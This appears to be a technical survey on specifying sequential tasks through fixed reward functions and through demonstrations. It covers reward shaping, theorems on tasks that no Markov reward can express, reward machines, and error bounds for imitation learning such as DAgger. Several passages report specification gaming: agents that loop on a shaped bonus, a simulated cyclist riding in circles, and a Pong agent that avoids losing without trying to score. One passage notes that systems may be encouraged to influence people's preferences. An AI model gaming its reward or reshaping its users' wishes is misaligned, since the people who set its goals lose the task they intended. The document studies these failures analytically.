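# The cost and limits of specifying sequential tasks by fixed reward functions and by demonstrations

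## Specifying a sequential task by reward or by demonstration

In a sequential task, each action changes the situation that the next action must deal with. Driving, cooking and chess are sequential tasks, but labelling a photograph is not. Engineers have two main ways of specifying such a task for a machine. In reinforcement learning, they write a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step, and the machine finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most reward. In imitation learning, they record demonstrations by someone who can already do the task and train the machine on the recordings. Both methods take human work, and each suits some tasks badly.

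### A robot clearing a table

Take a robot arm whose job is to move cups from a table into a sink. At each step it receives information about its situation and produces an action. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) describes a kind of system that receives camera images, joint angles and a written instruction. Its action is seven numbers, six for how the hand should move and turn and one for the gripper. Steps can also be much coarser. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) allow actions ranging from setting motor voltages to deciding whether to have lunch, so the calculations below count "lift the cup" as one step.

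A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A trajectory is a complete record of the situations met and the actions taken, such as the record of Monday evening's clearing from first cup to last. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in the task. At ten motor commands a second, a three-minute task has a horizon of 1,800.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, write it in the standard form, which for a trajectory τ comes to

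G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there is one cup and γ is 0.9. The robot lifts the cup, carries it over and lets go of it in the sink. The reward function gives −0.1 for each of the first two steps, to discourage dawdling, and 1 for the release. The return is −0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.81 × 1 = 0.62. A robot that hesitates for one extra step before letting go gets −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.729, or about 0.46.

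Cups slip and people leave them in different places, so the same policy produces different trajectories on different evenings. The learner therefore maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all these trajectories. The designer may care about a different measure, called the task metric, such as the share of evenings on which every cup reaches the sink unbroken. The task metric can coincide with the return, but many problems arise when it doesn't.

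### What "fixed" can mean

People use the phrase "fixed reward" for three different properties, and a reward can have one of them without the others.

A *stationary* reward follows the same rule at every time step. If a cup in the sink earns 1 during the first minute and 0.5 afterwards, the reward is not stationary. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers a more general case, in which the rule may also differ from one run of the task to the next.

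A *Markov* reward depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) lets it depend on the situation, the action and the situation that follows, but not on anything earlier. Suppose the robot should earn its reward for wiping the table only if it removed the cups first. A camera image of a clean, wet table doesn't show which happened first, so a reward computed from that image cannot depend on the order. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) observes that the most natural description of many practical tasks makes reward depend on history. Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a restriction on how one describes the situation, so whether a reward is Markov depends partly on what the designer includes in that description. The standard repair is to add a record of which cups left the table before the wiping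 began, which makes the same reward Markov.

A *frozen* reward is one that is not revised while the policy trains on it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, remark that treatments of reinforcement learning often assume a reward function that is given and fixed. Rewards learned from people are often revised during training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred (a preference comparison), fitted a reward function to the answers, and kept refitting it as new answers came in. They call the result "non-stationary", although no single fitted version depended on time. When they used only comparisons gathered at the beginning of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying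 to score any.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction from the opposite direction. A bonus for "the next item on the plan" is a fixed rule. It seems to change because it rewards dealing with the cups now and wiping later, but only its input, the current place in the plan, changes.

Some tasks provably can't be expressed by any reward that is both stationary and Markov, which is what "fixed reward" means from here on. This holds even if designers revise the reward during training, as long as every version is stationary and Markov. Claims about policies that exploit errors in a learned reward apply only when that reward is frozen. Surveys and project records mostly concern rewards that designers leave unchanged within a training run but rewrite between runs, so these rewards are fixed in a weaker sense than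 either of the other two.

### Sparse rewards and shaping

The simplest reward for the table is 1 when the last cup is in the sink and 0 at every other step. This reward is sparse, meaning that it comes only at success or failure, whereas a dense reward gives a signal at most steps. Booth and colleagues point out that a reward function that exactly matches the task metric is often sparse, because the metric often measures only whether the machine succeeded. Such a reward takes one line of code if something can detect success, but detecting it on a robot is not trivial, since the reward has to be computable from the robot's sensors. Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table as an example of a task for which it is unclear how to build a suitable reward.

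Learning from a sparse reward is the hard part. A robot that begins with random arm movements will almost never put ten cups in a sink, and while every trajectory returns 0, the learner has no basis for preferring one to another. Even after a lucky success, the single reward of 1 doesn't show which of the 1,800 commands produced it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, found this problem even on a nine-by-nine grid, where a simulated agent had to find the one gap in a line of lava and reach the far corner. After three million steps of training on a sparse reward, 22% of the agent's episodes still ran out of time, and in 88% of those it had never crossed the line.

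Designers therefore shape the reward by adding rewards for intermediate behaviour, so that the learner finds the goal sooner. Reward then serves both to define the task and to leave "bread crumbs" towards it, a distinction Abel and colleagues make following earlier work. Sutton and Barto advise against mixing the two. In their example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces finds a way to take them while losing the game.

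The table gives a small example of this. Take the sparse reward with one cup, γ = 0.9 and no time limit, and add a bonus of 1 each time the gripper lifts the cup. Lifting, carrying and releasing the cup now returns 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Repeatedly lifting the cup and putting it back on the table, forever, returns 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or about 5.26. The best policy under the new reward therefore never clears the table. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent scores well on the stated reward without doing the intended task. Klassen (2016) quotes a well-known early example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

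One might pay the lifting bonus only once per cup. That stops the endless accumulation, but as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes, a one-time milestone bonus can still change which trajectories score best. (It also makes the reward depend on history, unless the description of the situation records which cups the robot has already lifted.)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem altogether. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives a number to every situation, roughly how promising it is. The bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ is then

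F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let Φ be 1 while the cup is in the gripper and 0 otherwise. Lifting the cup earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Putting it back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later, so lifting the cup and putting it back adds nothing to the return. On the successful trajectory, the shaping rewards are 0.9 for lifting, −0.1 for carrying and −1 for letting go. After discounting, these also sum to zero (0.9 − 0.09 − 0.81 = 0), so clearing the table returns 0.81 with or without the shaping.

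This cancellation happens along any trajectory. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the discounted bonuses sum to the discounted final potential minus the initial potential. If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, a condition that *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the sum is −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every policy from a given starting state, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

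Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying the whole reward by a positive number may make a worse policy look best. Bahrpeyma lists later constructions that make such assumptions. The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending it to potentials that change over time.

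The guarantee covers the best policy, not whether or how quickly a learner finds it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with the same learning algorithm throughout. On the lava task, with the wider of two fields of view, a potential based on walking distance around the lava raised the average success rate over training from 0.56 to 0.84. A potential based on straight-line distance also satisfied the theorem, but its success rate was 0.45, not detectably different from that of the sparse reward. It also raised the share of early training episodes that ended in lava from 23% to 53%. This potential was negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, so stepping into the lava earned a bonus. They also tried a bonus for every step toward the goal, with no penalty for moving away, and none of the 20 runs learned the task. The grids were tiny and each condition had only ten runs, but the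 results are enough to show that shaping can preserve the best policy without helping a learner find it.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler, direct bonuses that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover.

### What a demonstration records

A full action demonstration of table clearing records the robot's sensor readings and the command sent to its motors at every step. One way to collect this data is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly, so the recorded actions are the robot's own. A video of someone clearing the same table provides at best the observations, without joint commands or grip force, and the hand it shows is human.

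The missing actions matter because the robot has to output actions. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) gives this as the reason engineers typically train robot policies to predict actions. But it also found that, with a fixed training budget, policies did better when half or more of the training samples went to other suitable targets, such as predicting future camera images. This held on two benchmarks and four real-robot tasks.

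Engineers use demonstrations in two ways. In behaviour cloning, they train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. This needs no reward function or trial and error, but small copying errors can lead the robot into unfamiliar situations and so to larger errors (compounding error). In inverse reinforcement learning, they infer a reward function that represents the demonstrator's goal, then train a policy to maximise it.

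Demonstrations can be consistent with more than one reward. Someone who always carries the cups to the sink might want them in the sink, or might only want them off the table and find the sink convenient. Ng and colleagues showed that adding a potential-based bonus never changes the best policy, so watching the best policy can never reveal whether the bonus was there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of reward changes that leave the best policies unchanged, and discusses how combining several sources of data can narrow the ambiguity.

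Reward and demonstration also work together. A sparse reward is much less of an obstacle once the robot sometimes succeeds. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) starts 96 robots with a policy already prepared for the task, then improves it using only records of success or failure, with no further demonstrations.

### Human work and expressive limits

Specifying a sequential task by reward or by demonstration raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how much human work the specification takes, whether in hours spent writing and rewriting a reward function or in hours steering a robot arm. The second is whether the specification can convey the task at all, however many hours go into it.

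A reward function for clearing a table could include a penalty for dropping a clean fork. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark that putting a meaningful dollar figure on this is challenging, but some number would presumably work if someone took the time to find it. They also prove that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express, however much effort goes into designing one. Demonstrations can likewise be laborious or infeasible. Recording five hundred demonstrations of table clearing is tedious but possible. Christiano and colleagues point out that people may find a behaviour too difficult to demonstrate when the robot has many joints and a body nothing like a person's. In that case, paying them for more hours may not help.

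A failed training run doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the learner couldn't find a solution. In the lava experiments, the sparse reward was easy to write and expressed the task correctly, but some runs still failed because the learner could not find the gap.

Each kind of evidence on these questions has limits. A proof can establish that no reward function, or no learner, will suffice under stated assumptions, but not how often real tasks meet them. Surveys record what practitioners say they do. Work records are better evidence of hours and quantities, though records from a project that used demonstrations seldom show how much work a reward function would have taken. Only a controlled experiment can compare both methods on the same task and attribute the difference to the method, but experimenters mostly use small tasks. Case reports from large systems can show that something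 has happened in practice, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens, since the organisation that runs the system usually decides what to publish.

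## What theory shows about tasks no fixed reward can express

Proving that no fixed reward can express a task requires definitions of "task" and "express." Different definitions give different theorems, and most replies to these theorems dispute the definitions rather than the proofs.

### Three meanings of "task"

Abel and colleagues define a task in three ways. In the first, the designer sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies share the highest expected return from the starting situation and every other policy gets less. In the second, the designer ranks policies and may leave some pairs unranked, and the expected returns must follow the ranking. In the third, the designer ranks trajectories of a fixed length. An example is reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway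 point in under twenty.

For each definition, they prove that there is a task in some environment that no fixed reward can express. Their main example has two situations and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one situation. Suppose a robot alternates between two tables, whatever it does, and wipes each with a red or a blue cloth. To avoid transferring anything between the tables, it should use a different colour at each. It doesn't matter which colour goes where, so two policies are acceptable.

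Let γ be 0.9 and let the robot start at the left table. Its visits to the left table then have a total discounted weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or 5.26, and its visits to the right table have a weight of 4.74. Write L(red) for the reward for using the red cloth at the left table, and so on. The four policies have these returns:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Red left, blue right | Yes | 5.26 L(red) + 4.74 R(blue) |
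| Blue left, red right | Yes | 5.26 L(blue) + 4.74 R(red) |
| Red at both | No | 5.26 L(red) + 4.74 R(red) |
| Blue at both | No | 5.26 L(blue) + 4.74 R(blue) |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, whatever the four rewards are. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, v, then the returns of the unacceptable ones add up to 2v. Neither can exceed v, so both equal v, and a robot that uses red everywhere scores as well as one that follows the instructions. According to Abel and colleagues, changing the discount factor or how the robot moves between the two situations doesn't fix this.

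The right cloth for one table depends on the robot's habit at the other, and a fixed reward can't take that into account. A fixed reward also fails on a grid when the task is to keep moving in one direction, no matter which. If the robot knows only its coordinates, they don't show which way it has been going, so no reward can favour continuing that way.

Some tasks become expressible under a looser standard, which requires every acceptable policy to earn a higher return than every unacceptable one but lets the acceptable policies' returns differ. For example, a reward of 1 for each use of red expresses the task "Use the red cloth at one or both tables". The return is 10 for red at both tables, 5.26 and 4.74 for the two mixed policies, and 0 for blue at both. The original cloth task can't be expressed even under this standard. Its two acceptable policies have the same total return as its two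 unacceptable ones, so they can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

### Settling for one acceptable policy

A designer could avoid the problem by choosing one of the acceptable policies and rewarding only that one. In the cloth task, this means giving a reward of 1 for red at the left table and 1 for blue at the right. The owner of the tables loses nothing if red always goes on the left. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current situation is optimal under some fixed reward.

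They nevertheless think this definition of a task is too weak. Learners rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward must also rank the imperfect policies they might end up with. The cloth reward does this badly. A robot that uses blue on the left and red on the right does exactly what the owner wanted and gets 0, while a robot that uses red at both tables gets 5.26. This doesn't matter if training reliably reaches the optimum, but training on a real robot usually stops short of it, and the reward may then favour worse policies over better ones.

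### Testing a task in a known environment

In small environments, a standard technique called linear programming can check whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take a given action in a given situation (the 5.26 and 4.74 above). Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the reward may take only a few specified values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists.

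The test requires a complete list of situations and the exact probability of every transition between them, which nobody has for a robot with a camera. It also requires a list of the acceptable policies. A designer who can write that list could install a policy from it, so the test is more useful to theorists than to engineers.

A task can pass the test in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. For example, a robot might have two docks, A and B, and two buttons. In one building, the green button keeps the robot where it is and the red one sends it to the other dock. In a second building, the buttons do the opposite. The task is to press green at A and red at B. In the first building, this policy takes the robot to A and keeps it there, so rewarding time spent at A expresses the task. In the second, the same policy takes the robot to B and keeps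 it there, so the designer has to reward time spent at B instead.

This proof covers only rewards that depend on where the robot is. Rewarding the correct button presses would work in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on what the robot does, but they have not proved it.

### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate define a task as a ranking of all policies and study three families of tasks that people might want. In the first, the designer has several rewards and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single fixed reward reproduces the resulting ranking, so does a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining a group's preferences. A fixed reward can express a weighted rule such as "one broken glass cancels out twenty cleared cups". Apart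 from degenerate cases, it cannot express strict priority for one objective over another, maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold, or judging a policy by whichever objective it serves worst.

Suppose a restaurant judges its robot by the worse-served of two tables. One policy clears ten cups from the first table and none from the second, another does the reverse, and a third, which the restaurant prefers, clears four from each. Now suppose the reward scores each policy by a weighted sum of the cups cleared from each table. If the first table's weight is at least as large as the second's, the first policy scores at least five times the sum of the weights, while the third scores only four times that sum. If the second table weighs more, the second policy likewise beats the third. So no pair of positive weights gives the third policy the highest score.

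Specialised learning algorithms exist for several of these rules, so a task that no fixed reward can express may still be learnable. The result matters more for systems that learn a reward from people's judgements, because most of them, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, fit a single fixed reward. If those people are applying a threshold or a strict priority, no amount of data will make the learned reward correct.

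### Risk and possibility

The second family concerns risk. A cautious designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying a concave function to the total reward, which makes each extra unit worth less than the last. With a square root, the sure 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth half of 3.32, or 1.66.

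If the task were only this one choice, the designer could write the rewards as 2.24, 3.32 and 0. The difficulty comes when rewards accumulate. Suppose each cleared cup earns 1, there is no discounting, and the designer wants the robot to maximise the expected square root of the total. The first cup must then add 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. The reward for a cup depends on how many came before it, so it isn't Markov unless the robot's description of the situation includes the count. Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two fixed rewards put all trajectories in the same order, one return is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. So no fixed reward can turn the return into its square root.

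Their theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, including ones the environment rules out. They accept that a suitable reward may exist in a particular environment, such as one that branches like a tree, so that each situation has only one possible past. But the designer would need to know that environment in detail, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different one.

Skalse and Abate call the third family modal tasks, which concern what the robot could do rather than what it does. Their example is the instruction always to be able to return to the start. In a building with a known floor plan, a designer could find every room whose door locks behind the robot and penalise entering it. Skalse and Abate prove that such a reward exists for each environment, but that no single fixed reward works in all of them unless the instruction doesn't really depend on the environment.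 This is a problem because the instruction is most useful when the designer doesn't know the building, or knows it only through an imperfect simulation.

### How the agent divides its time

Other goals concern the share of time that an agent spends in each situation. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study a large class of them, which includes exploring as evenly as possible and matching the way a demonstrator divides their time. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a sequential task. "Convex" describes the function that scores the division of time.)

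Suppose a cleaning robot leaves its charger every hour, cleans either the kitchen or the hall, and returns. Its owner wants it to spend half its cleaning time in each room. Let p be the share of trips to the kitchen, and let the reward be k for a kitchen trip and h for a hall trip. The average reward per trip is

pk + (1 − p)h = h + p(k − h).

This is a straight line in p. If k is larger than h, the best policy always cleans the kitchen, and if it is smaller, the best policy always cleans the hall. If they are equal, every division of time is equally good, including never cleaning the hall. No choice of k and h makes an even split the only best policy. Zahavy and colleagues prove the general point by noting that every fixed reward has at least one best policy that is deterministic, whereas some goals have none.

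Their solution treats training as a game between two players. One learns a policy for the current reward, and the other changes the reward based on how the agent has divided its time so far. For an even split, one of their rules sets the reward for each room to 1 minus twice its share of past trips. Suppose the robot first learns to clean only the kitchen. The reward is then −1 for the kitchen and 1 for the hall, so in the second round the robot learns to clean only the hall. The average split is now even, and the reward for both rooms is 0. If the robot happens to choose the kitchen in the third round, the kitchen's share rises to 2/3, its reward falls to −1/3, and the robot goes back to the hall. The kitchen's average share runs 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2.

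Each reward in this sequence is fixed, and none expresses the goal. If a designer stopped after any round and installed the latest policy, the robot would clean only one room. The solution is the average of the policies, which here means tossing a coin at the charger. Zahavy and colleagues prove that the average converges to a solution for any goal in their class, provided both players use learning algorithms with suitable performance guarantees.

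But a coin toss gives an even split only in the long run. Over ten trips, it produces five of each only about a quarter of the time, so the cleaning robot would do better to alternate. With an ordinary reward, the policy that is best on average over infinitely many runs is also best for a single run. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) show in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* that for goals about how time is divided, that policy can be much worse than the best single-run policy, which may have to depend on what happened earlier in the run. They also show that an equivalent problem with an ordinary reward exists if the description of the situation includes the history of the run.

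### Adding memory

Alternation is easy to reward once the robot's situation includes the room it cleaned last, because the robot can then get a reward of 1 for going to the other room. Similarly, if the situation includes the colour of the cloth it used last, the robot can get a reward of 1 for using the other colour. Because the tables alternate too, both acceptable policies earn the maximum reward and both unacceptable ones earn nothing.

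Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, propose a systematic way of doing this. A reward machine has a finite number of memory states. It moves from one to another when certain events happen, and each move carries a reward. This one is for the robot that should wipe the table only after removing the cups:

| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups on table | Robot wipes the table | Cups on table | 0 |
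| Cups on table | Last cup reaches the sink | Ready to wipe | 0 |
| Ready to wipe | Robot wipes the table | Finished | 1 |

A robot gets a reward of 0 for clearing the table and then 1 for wiping it, but gets nothing if it wipes first and clears afterwards. Once the robot's situation includes the memory state, the reward is Markov and standard learning algorithms can use it.

Reward machines can also branch, loop and reward intermediate steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* describes a game in which a miner must find equipment, then dig for ore, then go to market. The machine gives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, so it needs separate memory states for the two ores. In an office task from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), the agent receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three sub-tasks in the right order.

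Adding a memory of which of ten cups the robot has washed multiplies the number of situations by up to 1,024, and the learner may have to find out what to do in each. Abel and colleagues cite this kind of growth as one reason to study rewards without memory. A machine with finitely many states also can't keep an unlimited count, so it can't in general store the running totals that a risk-averse goal may need.

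A person or a program must also detect the events. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) asked a language model to write reward machines from plain descriptions of twelve tasks, such as picking up three coloured boxes in order. Of its 120 attempts, 114 were equivalent to an expert's machine and six were malformed. They then trained policies with the expert's machines, using the same model to detect events from images. On a grid task with three goals in a fixed order, the policies succeeded every time, compared with 31% for the best of three methods that used no reward machine.

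Recognising events was harder than writing the machine. In one simulated task, a robot had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. It succeeded 53% of the time when the model identified events from images, and 97% when the event labels were perfect. Parac and Ardon attribute the gap to the model's difficulty in recognising that a drawer or window is closed.

### Preferences that change

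Some goals change because the person's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a family of reward functions, one for each state the person's preferences might be in. The same step can then receive different rewards depending on what the person currently wants, and the system's own behaviour may affect what they want.

Suppose the owner of the table rates it 1 when it is clear and 0 when it is cluttered, but stops minding clutter after living with it for a week and then rates it 1 either way. A robot that maximises the owner's current ratings over several years loses very little by leaving the cups where they are.

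Adding the owner's present preferences to the description of the situation makes this reward Markov, but it doesn't settle whether the robot should follow the owner's original standard or the later one. The 2024 paper shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage systems to influence people in questionable ways in such settings. This failure differs from the one in the cloth task because the designer can write a fixed reward for either standard, but has to decide which one should count.

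### When a fixed reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask instead which preferences a fixed reward can represent. The hypothesis is Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. They start from a person's preferences between possible histories, and between lotteries over histories. They prove that a fixed reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy five conditions. They have also formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean 4.

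Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- The person can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good.
- The preferences don't run in circles.
- Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- If one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

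Under the fifth condition, which is new, adding the same first step to two possible futures can weaken the preference between them, by a factor that depends only on that step, but cannot reverse it.

The cloth task breaks the fifth condition. The robot should use blue on the right if it used red on the left, and red on the right if it used blue on the left, so the first step reverses which continuation is preferred. If the state includes the last colour used, "red after blue" and "red after red" are different steps, and the conflict disappears. Bowling and colleagues find that some risk-averse goals break the same condition, and that adding information to the state again solves the problem.

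Goals with constraints fail for another reason. Suppose a restaurant wants a robot to clear as many cups as possible while breaking no more than one glass a night on average. Plan A clears ten cups and breaks two glasses, while plan B clears five and breaks none. Only B is allowed, so the restaurant prefers it. Now suppose the robot follows its plan on a random half of nights and does nothing on the others. Plan A then averages five cups and one broken glass a night, which is allowed, while plan B averages only two and a half cups. The restaurant now prefers A, which violates the third condition. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints can violate the third and fourth conditions.

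This could be a fault in the restaurant's preferences or a limitation of reward, and the theorem is consistent with both interpretations. Limits on average breakage, emissions or delay are common in practice, and few people would call them irrational. Learning that such a limit violates an axiom does little to help a designer who has been given one.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defends a bolder thesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied with *Scalar reward is not enough*. The thesis concerns the abilities an agent might develop while pursuing some reward, such as perception and learning, whereas the impossibility theorems concern whether a particular task has a reward at all, so the theorems don't directly contradict it. An agent could become highly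 capable by maximising reward even though nobody can write a fixed reward for the cloth task. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both *Reward is enough* and the paper by Abel and colleagues that proves one of the impossibility theorems.

### What the proofs leave open

In their review *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare about a dozen formal ways of stating goals. They list constrained and risk-sensitive goals, strict priorities and temporal logic (a formal language for statements about the order of events) as more expressive than fixed rewards. A more expressive goal isn't always harder to work with. By their account, constrained and risk-sensitive goals still allow dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind many planning and learning algorithms, but strict priorities do not.

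Nobody knows how common inexpressible tasks are in practice. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, mostly with four situations and three actions, and ran their test on 200 sets at a time. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the counterexamples are not isolated oddities. But people don't choose tasks by drawing policies at random, and the tasks they do choose may be easier or harder to express. The same caution applies to Skalse and Abate's conclusion that fixed rewards can express almost none of the tasks in their three families, because it concerns what is mathematically possible, not what engineers need. Skalse and Abate also leave open how much a designer loses by using the best available fixed reward for a task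 that has no exact one. In the cloth task the loss can be zero, since either acceptable policy will do.

The theorems also give little information about how hard it is to write a reward that does exist. An experiment by Abel and colleagues suggests that this can be tricky even on a grid of twelve squares. The agent slipped sideways 35% of the time, and the task was to reach a goal while being extremely careful near a fire. The obvious reward, 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led the learner to policies slightly different from the two acceptable ones. A reward from the linear program led it to an acceptable policy, but only because the program already had the full map, the slip probabilities and the list of acceptable policies. Someone writing a reward by hand has none of this help, and can make mistakes even when the task is expressible. Abel and Ho remark that research on preferences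 has so far given little attention to how long a description preferences need, a question close to how much work it takes to write them down.

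## What theory shows about learning from demonstrations alone

The cloth task, which no fixed reward can express, is easy to demonstrate. Someone wipes the left table with a red cloth and the right table with a blue one, and a robot that copies them completes the task. If a second demonstrator swaps the colours, a policy fitted to both may end up using red everywhere. No robot copies perfectly, and most of the theory of imitation concerns how much its mistakes reduce performance.

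### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a robot copies a demonstrator for H steps. Let ε be the robot's error rate, the average chance per step that it would choose a different action from the demonstrator's in the situations the demonstrator meets. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected number of spoiled steps would be εH, or 0.1 when ε = 0.001 and H = 100.

But errors can compound, as when a robot knocks over a cup and no recording shows what to do next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost can then grow with the square of the horizon. The reasoning has three steps:

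1. Until its first mistake, the robot does exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it meets the same situations and the error rate ε applies.
2. The chance of at least one mistake during the run is no more than the sum of the chances at each step, which is εH.
3. After a mistake, anything may happen, but the run has only H steps, so it can't cost more than H.

The expected cost is therefore at most εH × H = εH². With the same numbers as before, this is 10 instead of 0.1.

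The cost reaches 10 if all the mistakes happen on the first step, because the robot then loses all 100 steps on 10% of runs. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the robot never recovers, the expected cost is about 4.9. Doubling the horizon to 200 steps raises this to 18.8, nearly four times as much.

### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

If the robot could stand the cup up again, a mistake would affect only a few steps instead of the rest of the run. Demonstrations rarely show how to do this, because a skilled demonstrator rarely knocks anything over. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a method called DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to collect the missing examples.

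The first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. In each later round, the robot runs its current policy, and the demonstrator says what they would do in every situation it reaches. The robot then trains a new policy on these answers and all the earlier data. The training data therefore includes new situations that the robot reaches through its own mistakes, together with the right responses.

How much this helps depends on how easily the demonstrator could recover from a mistake. Let m be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that a policy with error rate ε in the situations *it* reaches has an expected extra cost of at most mεH. If it takes three steps to set a fallen cup upright, the bound in the example is 3 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.3. If the cup breaks and the whole run fails, m can be as large as H,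 and the bound is 10 again.

A low error rate is also harder to achieve here than in behaviour cloning, because the policy must handle a wider range of situations. According to *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015), the guarantee is that either some round produces a policy that makes few mistakes, or the collected situations become too hard for the learner to fit.

DAgger requires a lot from the teacher, who must be available throughout training. In the driving game that Bagnell describes, the learned policy steers the car while the teacher supplies a preferred steering angle, which the program records but doesn't carry out. The teacher has to keep giving sensible answers as the car heads off the road, without seeing what those answers would have achieved. Even with unlimited data in each round, the guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to mH. In practice, DAgger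 can need far fewer. With the same number of labelled examples, it quickly cut the car's failures from three or four per lap to almost none.

The robot also has to run policies that are still bad, which matters more with real glasses than in a game. The demonstrator can limit the damage by taking control part of the time in the early rounds.

### How many demonstrations a longer task needs

The εH² bound starts from a policy with a given error rate, but it doesn't show that a sensible learner would end up with such a policy. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that a single demonstration is enough for behaviour cloning to perfectly learn the example Ross and Bagnell used to show their bound was tight.

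They therefore asked how well any learner could do with N demonstrations of a task that has a finite number of situations, S, and lasts H steps, where the demonstrator may follow a different rule at each step. They proved that for every learner there is a task on which its expected return falls short of the demonstrator's by at least a constant times SH²/N, up to a maximum proportional to H. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation at the same step, so no other method can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

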